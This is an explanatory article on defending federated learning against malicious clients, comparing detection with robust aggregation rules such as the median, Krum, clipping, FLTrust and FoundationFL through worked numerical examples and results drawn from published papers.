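# Detecting malicious clients versus robust aggregation in federated learning

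## Malicious clients in federated learning and the two ways to handle them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server coordinates the clients, which may be millions of phones or a few dozen banks or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the server only the result. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks on such systems, lists uses including word prediction on Google's phone keyboard and credit rating for small firms at WeBank, a Chinese online bank.

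The server has no access to the clients' data, so it cannot check what a client did with it. A client may send a harmful result, by accident or on purpose, and the server's operator can respond in two broad ways. Detection means identifying the malicious clients, then removing or investigating them. Robust aggregation means combining all the results with a rule that limits the influence of extreme ones, without deciding which clients are malicious.

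### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters). Each chosen client makes a few passes over its own data, nudging the parameters in whatever direction lowers the model's error there, and sends back the slightly different model that comes out. The server averages these models, takes the average as the new shared model, and starts again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named the averaging rule FedAvg:

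$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + \cdots + n_K w_K}{n_1 + n_2 + \cdots + n_K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients in the round, $w_k$ is the model that client $k$ sends back, and $n_k$ is the number of training examples it holds. A client with 600 examples counts twice as much as one with 300. Each client can instead send only its update, $w_k - w_{\text{old}}$, where $w_{\text{old}}$ is the model it received. The server then adds the weighted average of the updates to $w_{\text{old}}$ and gets the same result, because the clients' shares of the total add up to 1. An update contains one number for each model parameter, which comes to 1,663,370 numbers per client for one small digit-reading network that McMahan and colleagues trained.

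Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. Client data is rarely IID, because the data on a person's phone reflects that person's habits. McMahan and colleagues define data as non-IID when the error on one client's data can be an arbitrarily bad guide to the error over all clients' data. To simulate this, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, sorted images of handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 blocks and gave each client two, so most clients held only two of the ten digits. A client with only 3s and 8s will send a very different update from one with only 0s and 1s, even though both are honest.

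Much of the difficulty in judging clients comes from non-IID data, which makes honest updates differ widely. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, point out that an attacker can hide within this spread. In the experiments of *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), the detector FLDetector often failed to identify the malicious clients accurately, which the paper also attributes to non-IID data.

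### Ten clients, one number each

Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data and the model has a single parameter, so each update is one number. Eight clients are honest. Seven of them send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1. The eighth sends 2.4 because its data is rare; perhaps it is the only phone whose owner writes in a particular dialect. The other two clients are malicious and send −5 each.

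The eight honest updates average 1.15, which is the value the server should aim for. FedAvg over all ten updates gives −0.08, so the parameter decreases slightly even though eight of the ten updates would increase it.

The attackers in the example could also have sent more extreme values. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious participant can make any fixed weighted average equal any value it chooses. The attacker works out what to send by subtracting everyone else's contribution from the result it wants. In the example, if one attacker still sends −5, the first nine numbers add up to 4.2. The other attacker can then make the mean −3 by sending −34.2, which brings the total to −30.

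Now suppose two more honest clients, sending 0.9 and 1.1, replace the attackers in the same round. The mean of the ten honest updates is 1.12, and plain FedAvg is the right rule, since any method that gives a different result moves away from that mean for no gain. The operator does not know beforehand whether a round includes attackers. A central complaint in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) is that attackers give no notice, and methods that reweight or discard updates lower the model's performance even when nobody is attacking.

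### Faults and attacks

Clients can send bad updates without meaning to. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, gives examples such as a software bug that inverts the pixels of every image, a low-resolution camera, and a user who accidentally gives the wrong label. Researchers call a client Byzantine if it may send anything, for any reason. The term comes from a 1982 allegory about generals besieging a city, some of whom are traitors. A malicious client is a Byzantine client controlled by an attacker.

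A client's motive makes no difference to a robust average, because an update of −5 from a broken phone does the same damage as one from a saboteur. Motive matters a good deal to an operator who removes clients, because a hospital with a faulty scanner needs to be told about the fault rather than removed.

Attacks can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. The −5s are an untargeted attack that Zhang and colleagues call sign flipping, in which the attacker reverses an honest update (here 1.0) and multiplies it by some factor (here 5). A targeted attack, or backdoor, leaves overall accuracy alone and changes the model's answer only on inputs the attacker has chosen. In the survey's example, the model labels green cars as birds when a small mark is added to their photographs. Testing the model on ordinary photographs would not reveal this. According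 to the survey, Bhagoji and others showed that controlling 10% of the participating devices was enough to plant a backdoor, even with anomaly detectors running on the server.

The attacker can corrupt the training data, for instance by swapping labels, or write the update directly. Writing the update directly is at least as powerful, because bad data can only do harm through the update it produces. It also lets the attacker scale the update. In an attack known as model replacement, a client multiplies its backdoored update by roughly the number of participants, so the backdoor keeps its full strength after averaging.

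Li and colleagues based their case for detection on the fact that large changes, such as a factor of ten, are easy to see. They showed in a simple linear model that the harm depends on the size of what the attackers add and their share of the total weight, so an attacker with a given share has to add a lot to do much harm, which makes it stand out. This is a good argument against crude attacks but a weaker one against careful attacks, because small shifts can accumulate. The attack A Little Is Enough uses modest, well-aimed shifts from a few clients, which can spoil training while staying within the normal spread of updates. If the two attackers in the example send 0.7 instead of −5, the mean drops only from 1.15 to 1.06, but the client that now looks most suspicious is the honest one that sent 2.4.

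### What most methods assume

The most common assumption is that a majority of clients are honest. If five of ten clients send 1 and the other five send −5, the server can't tell from these values alone which five are malicious. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) therefore assumes in its proofs that a rule can at best tolerate malicious clients making up fewer than half of the total, which means four out of ten. Some rules tolerate fewer. A server with its own trustworthy data can exceed this limit because it can check clients against that data instead of only against each other.

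Most methods also need the server to see each update separately, which many real systems deliberately prevent. Secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols, lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. In the example it would receive only −0.8, from which it could neither find the two −5s nor compute a median. In 2016, McMahan and colleagues wrote that the server has no reason to keep updates after using them and no need to know who sent which, so clients might send them through an anonymising network such as Tor. Averaging would still work, but detection would not, because it depends on knowing the sender. Partial remedies exist, such as approximating a geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) with a few secure sums, but the survey leaves open which robust rules can run under secure aggregation.

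Designers tend to assume a worst-case attacker. Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's aggregation rule and every honest client's update, but that the server itself is secure.

### Finding the culprit or finding a safe average

Both approaches address the problem that Blanchard and colleagues had proved. Their solution, Krum, uses the one update closest to its nearest neighbours. They also noted the alternative, writing that the server could cancel a bad participant by setting its weight to zero, "but this requires means to detect which worker is Byzantine". Their work concerned machines in a distributed computing system, all drawing samples from the same data.

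In *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* (2019), Li, Cheng and colleagues contrasted "detection-based" methods with "defense-based" ones such as Krum, and objected that the latter protect the model "at a cost of honest clients". They credited an earlier detection method, Auror (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016), but thought its assumptions did not hold in federated learning. Their own detector is a small neural network that learns what normal updates look like and scores each new one by how badly it fits. A follow-up in 2020 extended the idea to backdoors.

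| | Detection | Robust aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A list of suspects; in the example, ideally the two clients that sent −5 | A combined update; in the example, ideally close to 1.15 |
| Memory across rounds | Often, to build up a case against a client | Usually none |
| Needed in advance | A picture of normal behaviour, from clean data, past updates or a threshold | Often a ceiling on the number of bad clients |
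| Typical error | Flags an honest client or misses a malicious one | Mutes honest clients with rare data and leaves attackers some pull |

The operator's options depend on what the method outputs. Li and colleagues gave four reasons in 2019 for identifying abnormal clients: to limit their effect on the model, to report them, to withhold the finished model from them, and to avoid paying them where clients earn rewards for taking part. A robust average helps only with the first.

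Records of past rounds help against an attacker who behaves well for several rounds and then strikes. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) considers this pattern the main weakness of filters that judge each round separately. FLDetector predicts a client's next model from earlier ones and flags the client if its actual models keep diverging from the predictions. This requires clients to take part repeatedly. A bank in a consortium of twenty may take part in every round, but a phone drawn from hundreds of millions will probably take part once, if at all, leaving no history to check. Aggregation rules can also use past rounds. Centered clipping, for example, uses the previous round's result as its reference point.

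What each method must know beforehand is less clear than the table suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' summary of 17 methods, four require a bound on the number of attackers, three use history and one needs clean data on the server. The four do not include the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Li and colleagues, however, say the trimmed mean does need the share of clients that are attackers, which no operator can know in advance. They have a point, since someone has to choose how many values to drop. Their own 2020 detector instead needs a public dataset from which to learn what normal looks like.

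A detector that removes the 2.4 along with the two −5s leaves seven updates with a mean of 0.97, and a server that takes the median of all ten gets 0.95. Both results are far better than the plain mean of −0.08, but both lose nearly everything the client with rare data had to contribute. The attackers also still affect the median, which would be 1.0 without them. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to robust aggregation because it leaves malicious clients in the system. They also argue that existing detectors misclassify too many honest clients.

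Papers name and divide the two approaches differently. Dou and colleagues write "prevention-based" where Li and colleagues wrote "defense-based", and many papers call both approaches defences. Zhang and colleagues divide defences into robust aggregation and outlier detection. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) lists robust aggregation, Byzantine detection and a hybrid class, while Younesi and colleagues list per-round filtering and reputation systems alongside robust aggregation. Filtering leaves out some updates for one round. It falls between the two approaches because the server acts on a suspicion about an update without concluding anything about the client.

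Some methods are hard to place under any scheme. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and weights each client's update by how closely its direction agrees with that of the server's update, giving zero weight to updates that point the other way. Dou and colleagues count this as detection, although it produces a weighted average. One version of Li and colleagues' 2019 detector excludes clients above a threshold, while the other only reduces their weight. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) describes a more recent design in which the server monitors the training error each client reports and flags sudden jumps or suspicious stalls. The server reduces the weight of a flagged client's updates for the next few rounds rather than excluding the client, then restores full weight if nothing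 else looks wrong.

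## Aggregating updates so that outliers count for less

A robust aggregation rule replaces the weighted average, and the rest of the training round stays the same. The rules differ in how they treat an update that lies far from the others. Some drop it, some shrink it, and some give it a lower weight. Krum uses only one client's update.

The table applies eight rules to the example's ten clients. Eight are honest, with updates of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 2.4, and two are attackers that each send −5. The honest mean is 1.15, and the plain mean of all ten is −0.08. "Tolerated" is the largest number of malicious clients, out of ten, that the published guarantees cover.

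| Rule | Treatment of an extreme update | Server must choose | Tolerated | Server's work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Dropped, parameter by parameter | Nothing | 4 | One sort per parameter | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean | Dropped, parameter by parameter | How many to trim | 4 | One sort per parameter | 0.95 |
| Krum | All updates replaced by one | Number of attackers, $f$ | 3 | Distance between every pair of clients | 1.0 |
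| Multi-Krum | Dropped whole | $f$, and how many to keep | 3 | As Krum | 1.15 |
| Geometric median | Down-weighted | Nothing | 4 | About three averages | 0.91 |
| Norm clipping | Shrunk | Largest allowed length | No fixed number | One pass | 0.53 |
| Centred clipping | Pulled towards the last result | Radius | 1 | One pass | 0.82 |
| FLTrust | Down-weighted or dropped, and rescaled | A clean dataset | Any number | One extra training run, one pass | 1.0 |

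Some of these results depend on settings explained below. In the formulas, $u_k$ is client $k$'s update, $K$ is the number of clients in the round, and $\lVert u \rVert$ is the length of a vector $u$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### Median and trimmed mean

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that handle each model parameter separately. For the median, the server sorts the $K$ values it received for a parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if $K$ is even. The fifth and sixth values in the example are 0.9 and 1.0, so the median is 0.95.

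For the trimmed mean, the server removes the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values and averages the rest:

$$\text{TM}[j] = \frac{1}{K-2b}\sum_{k \in S_j} u_k[j]$$

Here $u_k[j]$ is client $k$'s value for parameter $j$, and $S_j$ is the set of clients left after trimming that parameter. With $b = 2$ the server removes both −5s, the 2.4 and one of the 1.1s. The other six add up to 5.7, so the result is again 0.95.

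The server can do all this without judging which clients are malicious. Whatever two attackers send, this round's median stays between 0.95 and 1.05, and the trimmed mean stays between 0.95 and 1.25. The median reaches 1.05 when both attackers send huge positive numbers, which makes 1.0 and 1.1 the middle pair. Blanchard and colleagues explain why the median is bounded in general. If fewer than half the values are malicious, it always has an honest value on each side.

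Because the server sorts each parameter separately, it may trim a client's value for one parameter and keep its value for the next. Suppose the model had a second parameter, for which the client that sent 2.4 sent an ordinary value and one of the clients that sent 1.0 sent the lowest value. The server would then trim the first client only for the first parameter and the second client only for the second. An attacker that sends extreme values for a few parameters therefore keeps its influence on the others. The combined update probably matches no single client's update, and the method gives an operator no list of rejected clients.

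Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires an estimate of the number of attackers, and underestimating is the worse mistake. With $b = 1$, one of the −5s survives and the result is 0.225. With $b = 3$ or $b = 4$ it is still 0.95, so overestimating does no harm in this round. In general it does some harm, because the error bound that Yin and colleagues proved grows with the trimmed share.

Published tests often avoid this problem by setting the rule's parameter to the true number of attackers. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) does so for both the trim level and Krum's $f$, and acknowledges that this favours those two rules.

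Yin and colleagues also asked how good any rule could be. Suppose each of $K$ clients holds $N$ examples drawn from the same distribution, and a share $\alpha$ of the clients are malicious. For well-behaved (strongly convex) problems, no method can achieve an error of lower order than

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{NK}}$$

The first term is the error caused by the attackers, and recruiting more clients doesn't reduce it if the malicious share stays the same. The second is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as clients are added. The trimmed mean achieves an error of this order. The median's error has an extra term of order $1/N$, which matters when each client has little data.

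In their experiment, 40 machines trained a simple digit classifier, and two of them had systematically wrong labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on). With plain averaging, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. The median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. The data was IID and the trim level exactly matched the share of bad machines, so this is close to a best case.

Handling parameters separately can also increase the error in large models. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the rules under a weaker assumption about the noise. Under that assumption, the error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can exceed the best achievable error by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For the digit-reading network with 1,663,370 parameters, that factor is about 1,290 in the worst case,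 though the error in real training is far smaller.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues wanted to judge each update as a whole. Two attackers, though not one, can exploit a rule that chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose one attacker sends −100 and the other sends −10.09, which is the mean of all ten updates. The mean of a set of points always has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server would choose −10.09.

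Krum, which they named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, avoids this by counting only near neighbours. The server gives each client the score

$$s(k) = \sum_{i \in N(k)} \lVert u_k - u_i \rVert^2$$

where $N(k)$ contains the $K - f - 2$ updates closest to $u_k$, and $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server is prepared for. It then uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

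In the example with $f = 2$, each client has six neighbours. Each client at 1.0 has one neighbour at the same value, four at a distance of 0.1 and one at 0.2, so its score is 0.08. The other scores are 0.11 for the client at 0.9, 0.19 for 1.1, 0.28 for 0.8, 11.80 for 2.4 and 175.26 for −5. The two clients at 1.0 tie for the lowest score, and the server picks the one with the lower identification number.

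The two attackers at −5 fail because each can count only one other attacker as a neighbour, so its remaining five neighbours must be honest. A malicious update can be selected only if it is close to honest ones.

The original rule requires $2f + 2 < K$, so a round of ten can include at most three attackers. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slight variant that ignores one fewer distant neighbour and works for any $f$ below $K/2$, so it tolerates up to four attackers in ten. The bound on this variant's squared error grows with $f$, from 8 times the variance among honest updates with two attackers in ten to 18 times with four.

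Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum holds only when honest updates vary little compared with the size of the true update. For $K = 10$ and $f = 2$, their formula requires the true update to be more than six times as long as an honest client's typical deviation from it. The honest clients in the example deviate by about 0.48 from a mean of 1.15, so the guarantee does not apply, even though Krum gives a sensible answer. The condition also fails late in training, because the true update shrinks as the model nears a good solution and the noise does not. Blanchard and colleagues say that attackers can then use the noise to bias which update Krum chooses.

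Closeness to other updates is a weak test of whether an update is honest. In a model with a million parameters, honest updates can lie far from one another, so a harmful update can also lie far from them without being an outlier. When Cao and colleagues had 20 of 100 clients run an attack designed to get a malicious update chosen, Krum's error on handwritten digits rose from 10% to 90%.

The other drawback is the amount of computation. The server has to compute the distance between every pair of clients, which means 45 distances for ten clients and 499,500 for a thousand, each over every parameter in the model.

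Krum also uses only one client's update, which wastes the other clients' work. Multi-Krum averages several updates instead. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, the server runs Krum, sets the selected update aside, and repeats this on the remaining updates until it has $m$ updates to average. Their proof requires $2f + 2 < K - m$, which allows at most three updates in the example (1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.97).

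A simpler version scores the clients once and averages the updates of the $m$ lowest scorers. With $m = 8$, it averages all eight honest clients, including the one with rare data, and gets exactly 1.15. No other rule in the table achieves this, but the server has to guess the right $m$. With $m = 7$, it leaves out the rare-data client's update of 2.4 and gets 0.97. With $m = 9$, it includes one attacker and gets 0.47.

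Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the simpler version was provably robust. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* proves that a slightly adapted form tolerates any $f$ below half. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, describe their proof as the first for MultiKrum, presumably meaning without that adaptation. Their error bounds for MultiKrum are never worse than those for Krum, and are better in the regimes they consider realistic.

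Multi-Krum resembles detection because the server leaves out whole clients. In the example, the two it omits are the attackers. But with $m = K - f$, the server omits $f$ clients in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking, so being left out is poor evidence that a client is malicious.

### The geometric median

The geometric median extends the median to whole vectors. The server looks for the point $z$ that solves

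$$\min_z \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \lVert z - u_k \rVert$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is client $k$'s share of the training data. The aggregate is robust because the distances are not squared. Squaring them would give the weighted mean, which a single distant update can move arbitrarily far. The aggregate stays bounded as long as the corrupted clients hold less than half the total weight.

No formula gives the point directly. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, find it by repeated averaging, and call the method RFA. The server starts from some estimate $z$, gives each client the weight

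$$\beta_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\max(\nu, \lVert z - u_k \rVert)}$$

takes the weighted average as its new estimate, and repeats. The tiny constant $\nu$ prevents division by zero. If the server starts from the plain mean of −0.08, the estimates in the example are 0.72, 0.88 and 0.91 after one, two and three steps. In the third step the two attackers together carry about 0.2% of the weight. The honest client that sent 2.4 carries about 0.4%, so it is nearly as mute as they are.

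The server doesn't need to estimate the number of attackers. Each step is a weighted average, so the method can run under secure aggregation. Three steps are usually enough, and they require three times as much communication as FedAvg.

In the secure version, however, the server cannot see the updates, so each client calculates its own weight, and a malicious client can lie about it. Pillutla and colleagues explicitly exclude fully Byzantine clients from their claims, which cover clients that send a corrupted update but then follow the aggregation protocol honestly. A server that sees every update can avoid the problem by doing the whole calculation itself.

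The experiments used handwritten characters from 1,000 writers and lines from 628 Shakespeare roles. When corrupted clients reversed the direction of the average, FedAvg diverged in nearly every setting, but RFA still converged. When only the training data was corrupted, RFA clearly outperformed FedAvg on a linear model and did about as well on the two neural networks.

### Clipping

Norm clipping keeps every client in the average but limits how much each can contribute. If an update $u_k$ has a norm above a chosen threshold $\tau$, the server multiplies it by $\tau / \lVert u_k \rVert$, which shortens it without changing its direction. With $\tau = 1.5$, the 2.4 becomes 1.5 and each −5 becomes −1.5, so the mean of the ten values is 0.53.

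This result has the right direction but only about half the right size. No other norm does much better, and the best possible result is 0.57, at a norm of 1.1. A looser norm lets more of the attack through, giving 0.32 at a norm of 3 and −0.08 at 5, where the attack has its full effect. A norm of 0.5 shrinks the honest updates too and gives 0.3. Clipping limits the size of the updates from the two malicious clients out of ten, but those updates still offset part of the honest ones.

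Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, improved on this by measuring length from a better starting point than zero. In centred clipping, the server starts from the previous round's result $v$ and limits how far each update can move it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_k - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_k - v \rVert}\right)$$

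If the last round gave 1.0, clipping around that value with the same radius of 1.5 gives 0.82. Most honest updates lie close to 1.0, so the server can use a much smaller radius without changing them, and a radius of 0.5 gives 0.93. Plain clipping can't use such a small radius because the honest updates are long and would be clipped too.

A poor starting point slows convergence but doesn't ruin the result. With a starting point of 0 and a radius of 1.5, the first step is the same as plain clipping and gives 0.53. Repeating the step gives 0.69, then 0.74, and the result settles at 0.76.

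The computation grows in proportion to the number of clients, whereas Krum's grows with the square of that number. The proof covers only up to 10% malicious clients, so it doesn't apply to the example, which has 20%. Karimireddy and colleagues said they had not tried to optimise the 10% limit, and their experiments used larger shares of attackers, with 5 and sometimes 11 among 25 machines.

The server still has to guess the radius, because the radius should match the spread of honest updates, which the server doesn't know. Karimireddy and colleagues found little difference in final accuracy between radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000, which is reassuring. But a radius of 1,000 may hardly clip anything, so the result may have more to do with their particular attacks than with the choice of radius.

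Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that attackers can leave any memoryless method with an error that further training never removes. Most of these rules have this weakness, because the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median use no information from earlier rounds. The attackers only need small shifts that accumulate, as in A Little Is Enough. Centred clipping also lost accuracy under that attack.

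Their remedy is momentum, where each client sends a running average of its recent gradients (the directions in which its error falls fastest) instead of the latest one. Random noise in honest gradients mostly cancels over ten or twenty rounds, but an attacker's steady push does not, so it starts to stand out and an ordinary robust rule can limit it. Like FLDetector, this works only if the same clients take part repeatedly, and the attackers' identities must also stay fixed.

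### FLTrust

All the rules so far compare clients with one another, apart from centred clipping's use of the last result. FLTrust compares them with the update $u_0$ that the server gets from its own clean data, 100 examples in most of Cao and colleagues' tests. Each client's trust score is

$$T_k = \max\!\left(0, \frac{u_k \cdot u_0}{\lVert u_k \rVert\, \lVert u_0 \rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and averages them by trust:

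$$u = \frac{1}{\sum_k T_k}\sum_{k=1}^{K} T_k\, \frac{\lVert u_0 \rVert}{\lVert u_k \rVert}\, u_k$$

If a model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0), a client that sends (0.5, 0) gets a trust score of 1, and the server lengthens the client's update to (1, 0). A client that sends (2, 2) points 45 degrees away, so it gets a score of 0.71 and the server shortens the client's update to (0.71, 0.71). A client that sends (−5, 0) gets a score of 0 and is left out of the average. The average weighted by trust score is (0.88, 0.29).

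If the server's own update is 1.0 in the ten-client example, FLTrust gives the two −5s zero weight and rescales the other eight updates to 1.0, so the result is also 1.0. FLTrust always returns the server's update when there is only one parameter, as there is here. In a model with many parameters, the clients help to set the direction, but the result can never be longer than the server's update.

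Cao and colleagues removed the parts of the rule one at a time to see what each does, using handwritten digits and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The complete rule had an error of 5 or 6% in every test.

- When opposing updates kept their negative scores, the error was 28% with no attack and at least 90% under every attack.
- Without rescaling, the rule failed only against attackers who enlarged their updates, but there the error reached 94%.
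- When the server's own update joined the average as if from a fully trusted client, an attack designed against FLTrust drove the error to 94%.
- The server training alone on its 100 examples had an error of 21%, so the clients' data was still doing most of the work.

FLTrust does not need an honest majority. When 60% of clients were malicious and used an attack designed against FLTrust, its error on IID digit data was 4%, the same as FedAvg's with no attack. Cao and colleagues' proof covers any number of malicious clients, but it assumes that the clients' data and the server's come from the same distribution.

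The server must therefore guess how good its clean data is instead of how many attackers there are. In the example, if the server's data were unrepresentative enough to give an update of −0.1, all eight honest clients would get a score of 0 and the two attackers would get full trust. Cao and colleagues report that the rule works if the clean data does not differ too much from the clients' data. They suggest collecting the clean data by hand, as Google does when it asks employees to type on its keyboard.

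Fang and colleagues object that a server can seldom know what its clients' data looks like, and that holding such a dataset may raise privacy concerns. Minghong Fang, their first author, was also one of the two lead authors of FLTrust.

### FoundationFL

Fang and colleagues' alternative, FoundationFL, keeps the median and trimmed mean but adds copies of one central update before the server applies either rule. The copies narrow the spread in which attackers can hide.

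The server first builds two artificial updates, $u_{\max}$ with the largest value any client sent for each parameter, and $u_{\min}$ with the smallest. Each client's score is its distance to the nearer of the two:

$$s_k = \min\left(\lVert u_k - u_{\max} \rVert,\ \lVert u_k - u_{\min} \rVert\right)$$

The server adds $K/2$ copies of the update with the highest score, which is the one farthest from both extremes, and then takes the median or trimmed mean of all $1.5K$ updates. One sentence in the paper describes a high score as a sign of malice, but the algorithm copies the highest-scoring update, which fits the rest of the argument.

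In the example the extremes are 2.4 and −5. The client at 0.8 has the highest score, 1.6, so the server adds five more 0.8s. The median of the fifteen values is 0.8, and the trimmed mean with two values cut from each end is 0.88. Without the copies both rules give 0.95, which is closer to 1.15. One round with one parameter says little about training a neural network, but it shows that the copied update can lie at the edge of the honest group, on the attackers' side.

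The experiments are much more favourable. Fang and colleagues used six datasets, 12 attacks and ten other aggregation rules, with 20% of clients malicious. The table gives the test error under the Trim attack, which is designed to push the median and trimmed mean as far as possible in the wrong direction. Its datasets are handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), phone sensor readings (HAR), shopping records (Purchase) and photographs of faces (CelebA).

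| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean with copies | Median | Median with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | 27% | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18% | 47% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| HAR | 5% | 26% | 8% | 16% | 9% |
| Purchase | 17% | 47% | 21% | 48% | 24% |
| CelebA | 23% | 48% | 23% | 46% | 26% |

On CIFAR-10, the sixth dataset, which consists of small colour photographs, several malicious clients split a backdoor trigger between them. The attack succeeded on 96% of targeted inputs when the server used the trimmed mean, and on 1% once the server added copies.

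The method also worked when the trim level was wrong. With 100 clients and a trim level of 30, the error on digits was at most 7% whether 10 or 20 clients were malicious. Fang and colleagues also tried estimating the trim level by splitting the clients into two clusters each round and treating the smaller one as malicious, which gave an error of at most 8%. With up to 45 malicious clients, the error was no higher than 12%. With 50, the method failed, and under one attack the error was 64% with the trimmed mean and 27% with the median.

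They conclude that federated learning doesn't need new robust rules, only better use of the old ones. This depends partly on what counts as a new rule. Choosing one client's update and giving it extra votes equal to half the number of clients is a substantial new step, even if a familiar median follows it.

Attackers can also target the selection step. When the server used the chosen update alone, without the median or trimmed mean, the error was 8% with no attack and 91% under the attack designed for Krum. Fang and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to extreme values in some parameters of the chosen update. More simply, the server may choose an attacker's update.

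This is easy to arrange in the example. Suppose one attacker stays at −5 and the other sends −1.3, halfway between the two extremes. The −1.3 update now has the highest score, 3.7, so the server makes five copies of it. The trimmed mean falls to −0.07, compared with 0.95 without the copies. The median stays at 0.8, but if three of the ten clients were attackers and the server copied one of their updates, malicious values would be a majority of the fifteen.

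Fang and colleagues argue that attackers cannot see the copies because the server is secure. But the copies duplicate a client's update by a published formula, and the paper's threat model lets the attacker see every client's update, so the attacker can work out which one the server will choose. The paper tests two attacks that it calls adaptive, one that adds small perturbations to honest updates and one that tunes the scaling of a backdoor. As described, neither is designed to get a malicious update chosen in the scoring step. The convergence proof doesn't settle the matter either, because it assumes the server generates the extra updates from a clean dataset, which the method does not have.

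## Why robust aggregation loses accuracy from honest clients

In the quiet round, two more honest clients replace the attackers. The ten updates are 0.8, 0.9 (three clients), 1.0 (two clients), 1.1 (three clients) and 2.4 from the client with rare data. The correct aggregate is their mean, 1.12.

The median, the trimmed mean with two values cut from each end, Krum's choice and Multi-Krum's average of eight updates are all 1.0. Norm clipping at 1.5 gives 1.03. Centred clipping reaches 1.12 if the last result was 1.0 and the radius is 1.5, but only because 2.4 then lies inside the radius and the server clips nothing.

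The shortfall combines three effects: a bias against unusual clients, extra random noise, and the fact that the bias repeats in every round.

### Bias

Robust aggregation rules estimate the centre of most client updates, while the mean also includes updates far from it. The two agree when honest updates are spread evenly around the centre, but they differ when client data is skewed, as it often is, with many ordinary clients and a few whose updates all deviate in the same direction.

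In the example, the phone owner who writes in a dialect loses accuracy. The other nine clients average 0.98, so a result of 1.0 suits them slightly better than 1.12 would. A test set of mostly ordinary text would barely show the loss. Younesi and colleagues likewise criticize Krum and the trimmed mean because valid updates from clients with rare data can look like statistical anomalies.

Robust aggregation can be biased even without a rare client. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example with no outliers, in which eleven honest clients send −1 and ten send +1. The mean is about −0.05, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return −1, so a majority of one client decides the whole step. These rules look for a typical client, and no client here is typical of the group.

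### Noise

Now suppose all clients have the same kind of data, and their updates differ only because each trained on a different random sample. The updates then follow a normal distribution around the right value, and neither the mean nor the median is biased.

The median is still less precise than the mean. With many clients, its variance is $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times that of the mean. With ten clients, the factor is about 1.4. A server that takes the median therefore needs roughly 157 clients to match the precision of averaging 100. The trimmed mean falls in between, depending on how much the server trims.

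Krum does worse because the server uses only one of the $K$ updates. In a model with many parameters, all the updates lie at roughly the same distance from the right value, so choosing the most central one helps little. The variance of the chosen update is close to that of any single client's update, which is about ten times the variance of the mean when there are ten clients.

Sampling noise is the easiest of the three effects to reduce. Clients can train on larger samples or send running averages of their gradients (momentum). Karimireddy and colleagues point out that larger samples don't reduce bias, since a client that holds only 3s and 8s will send an update that reflects only those digits, however many examples it uses.

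### Repetition

Random errors mostly cancel over time. If the server makes an independent error of about 0.12 in each of 100 rounds, the errors add up to about 1.2. If the errors are all in the same direction, they add up to 12. Bias accumulates in this second way because a client with rare data in one round will also have rare data in the next.

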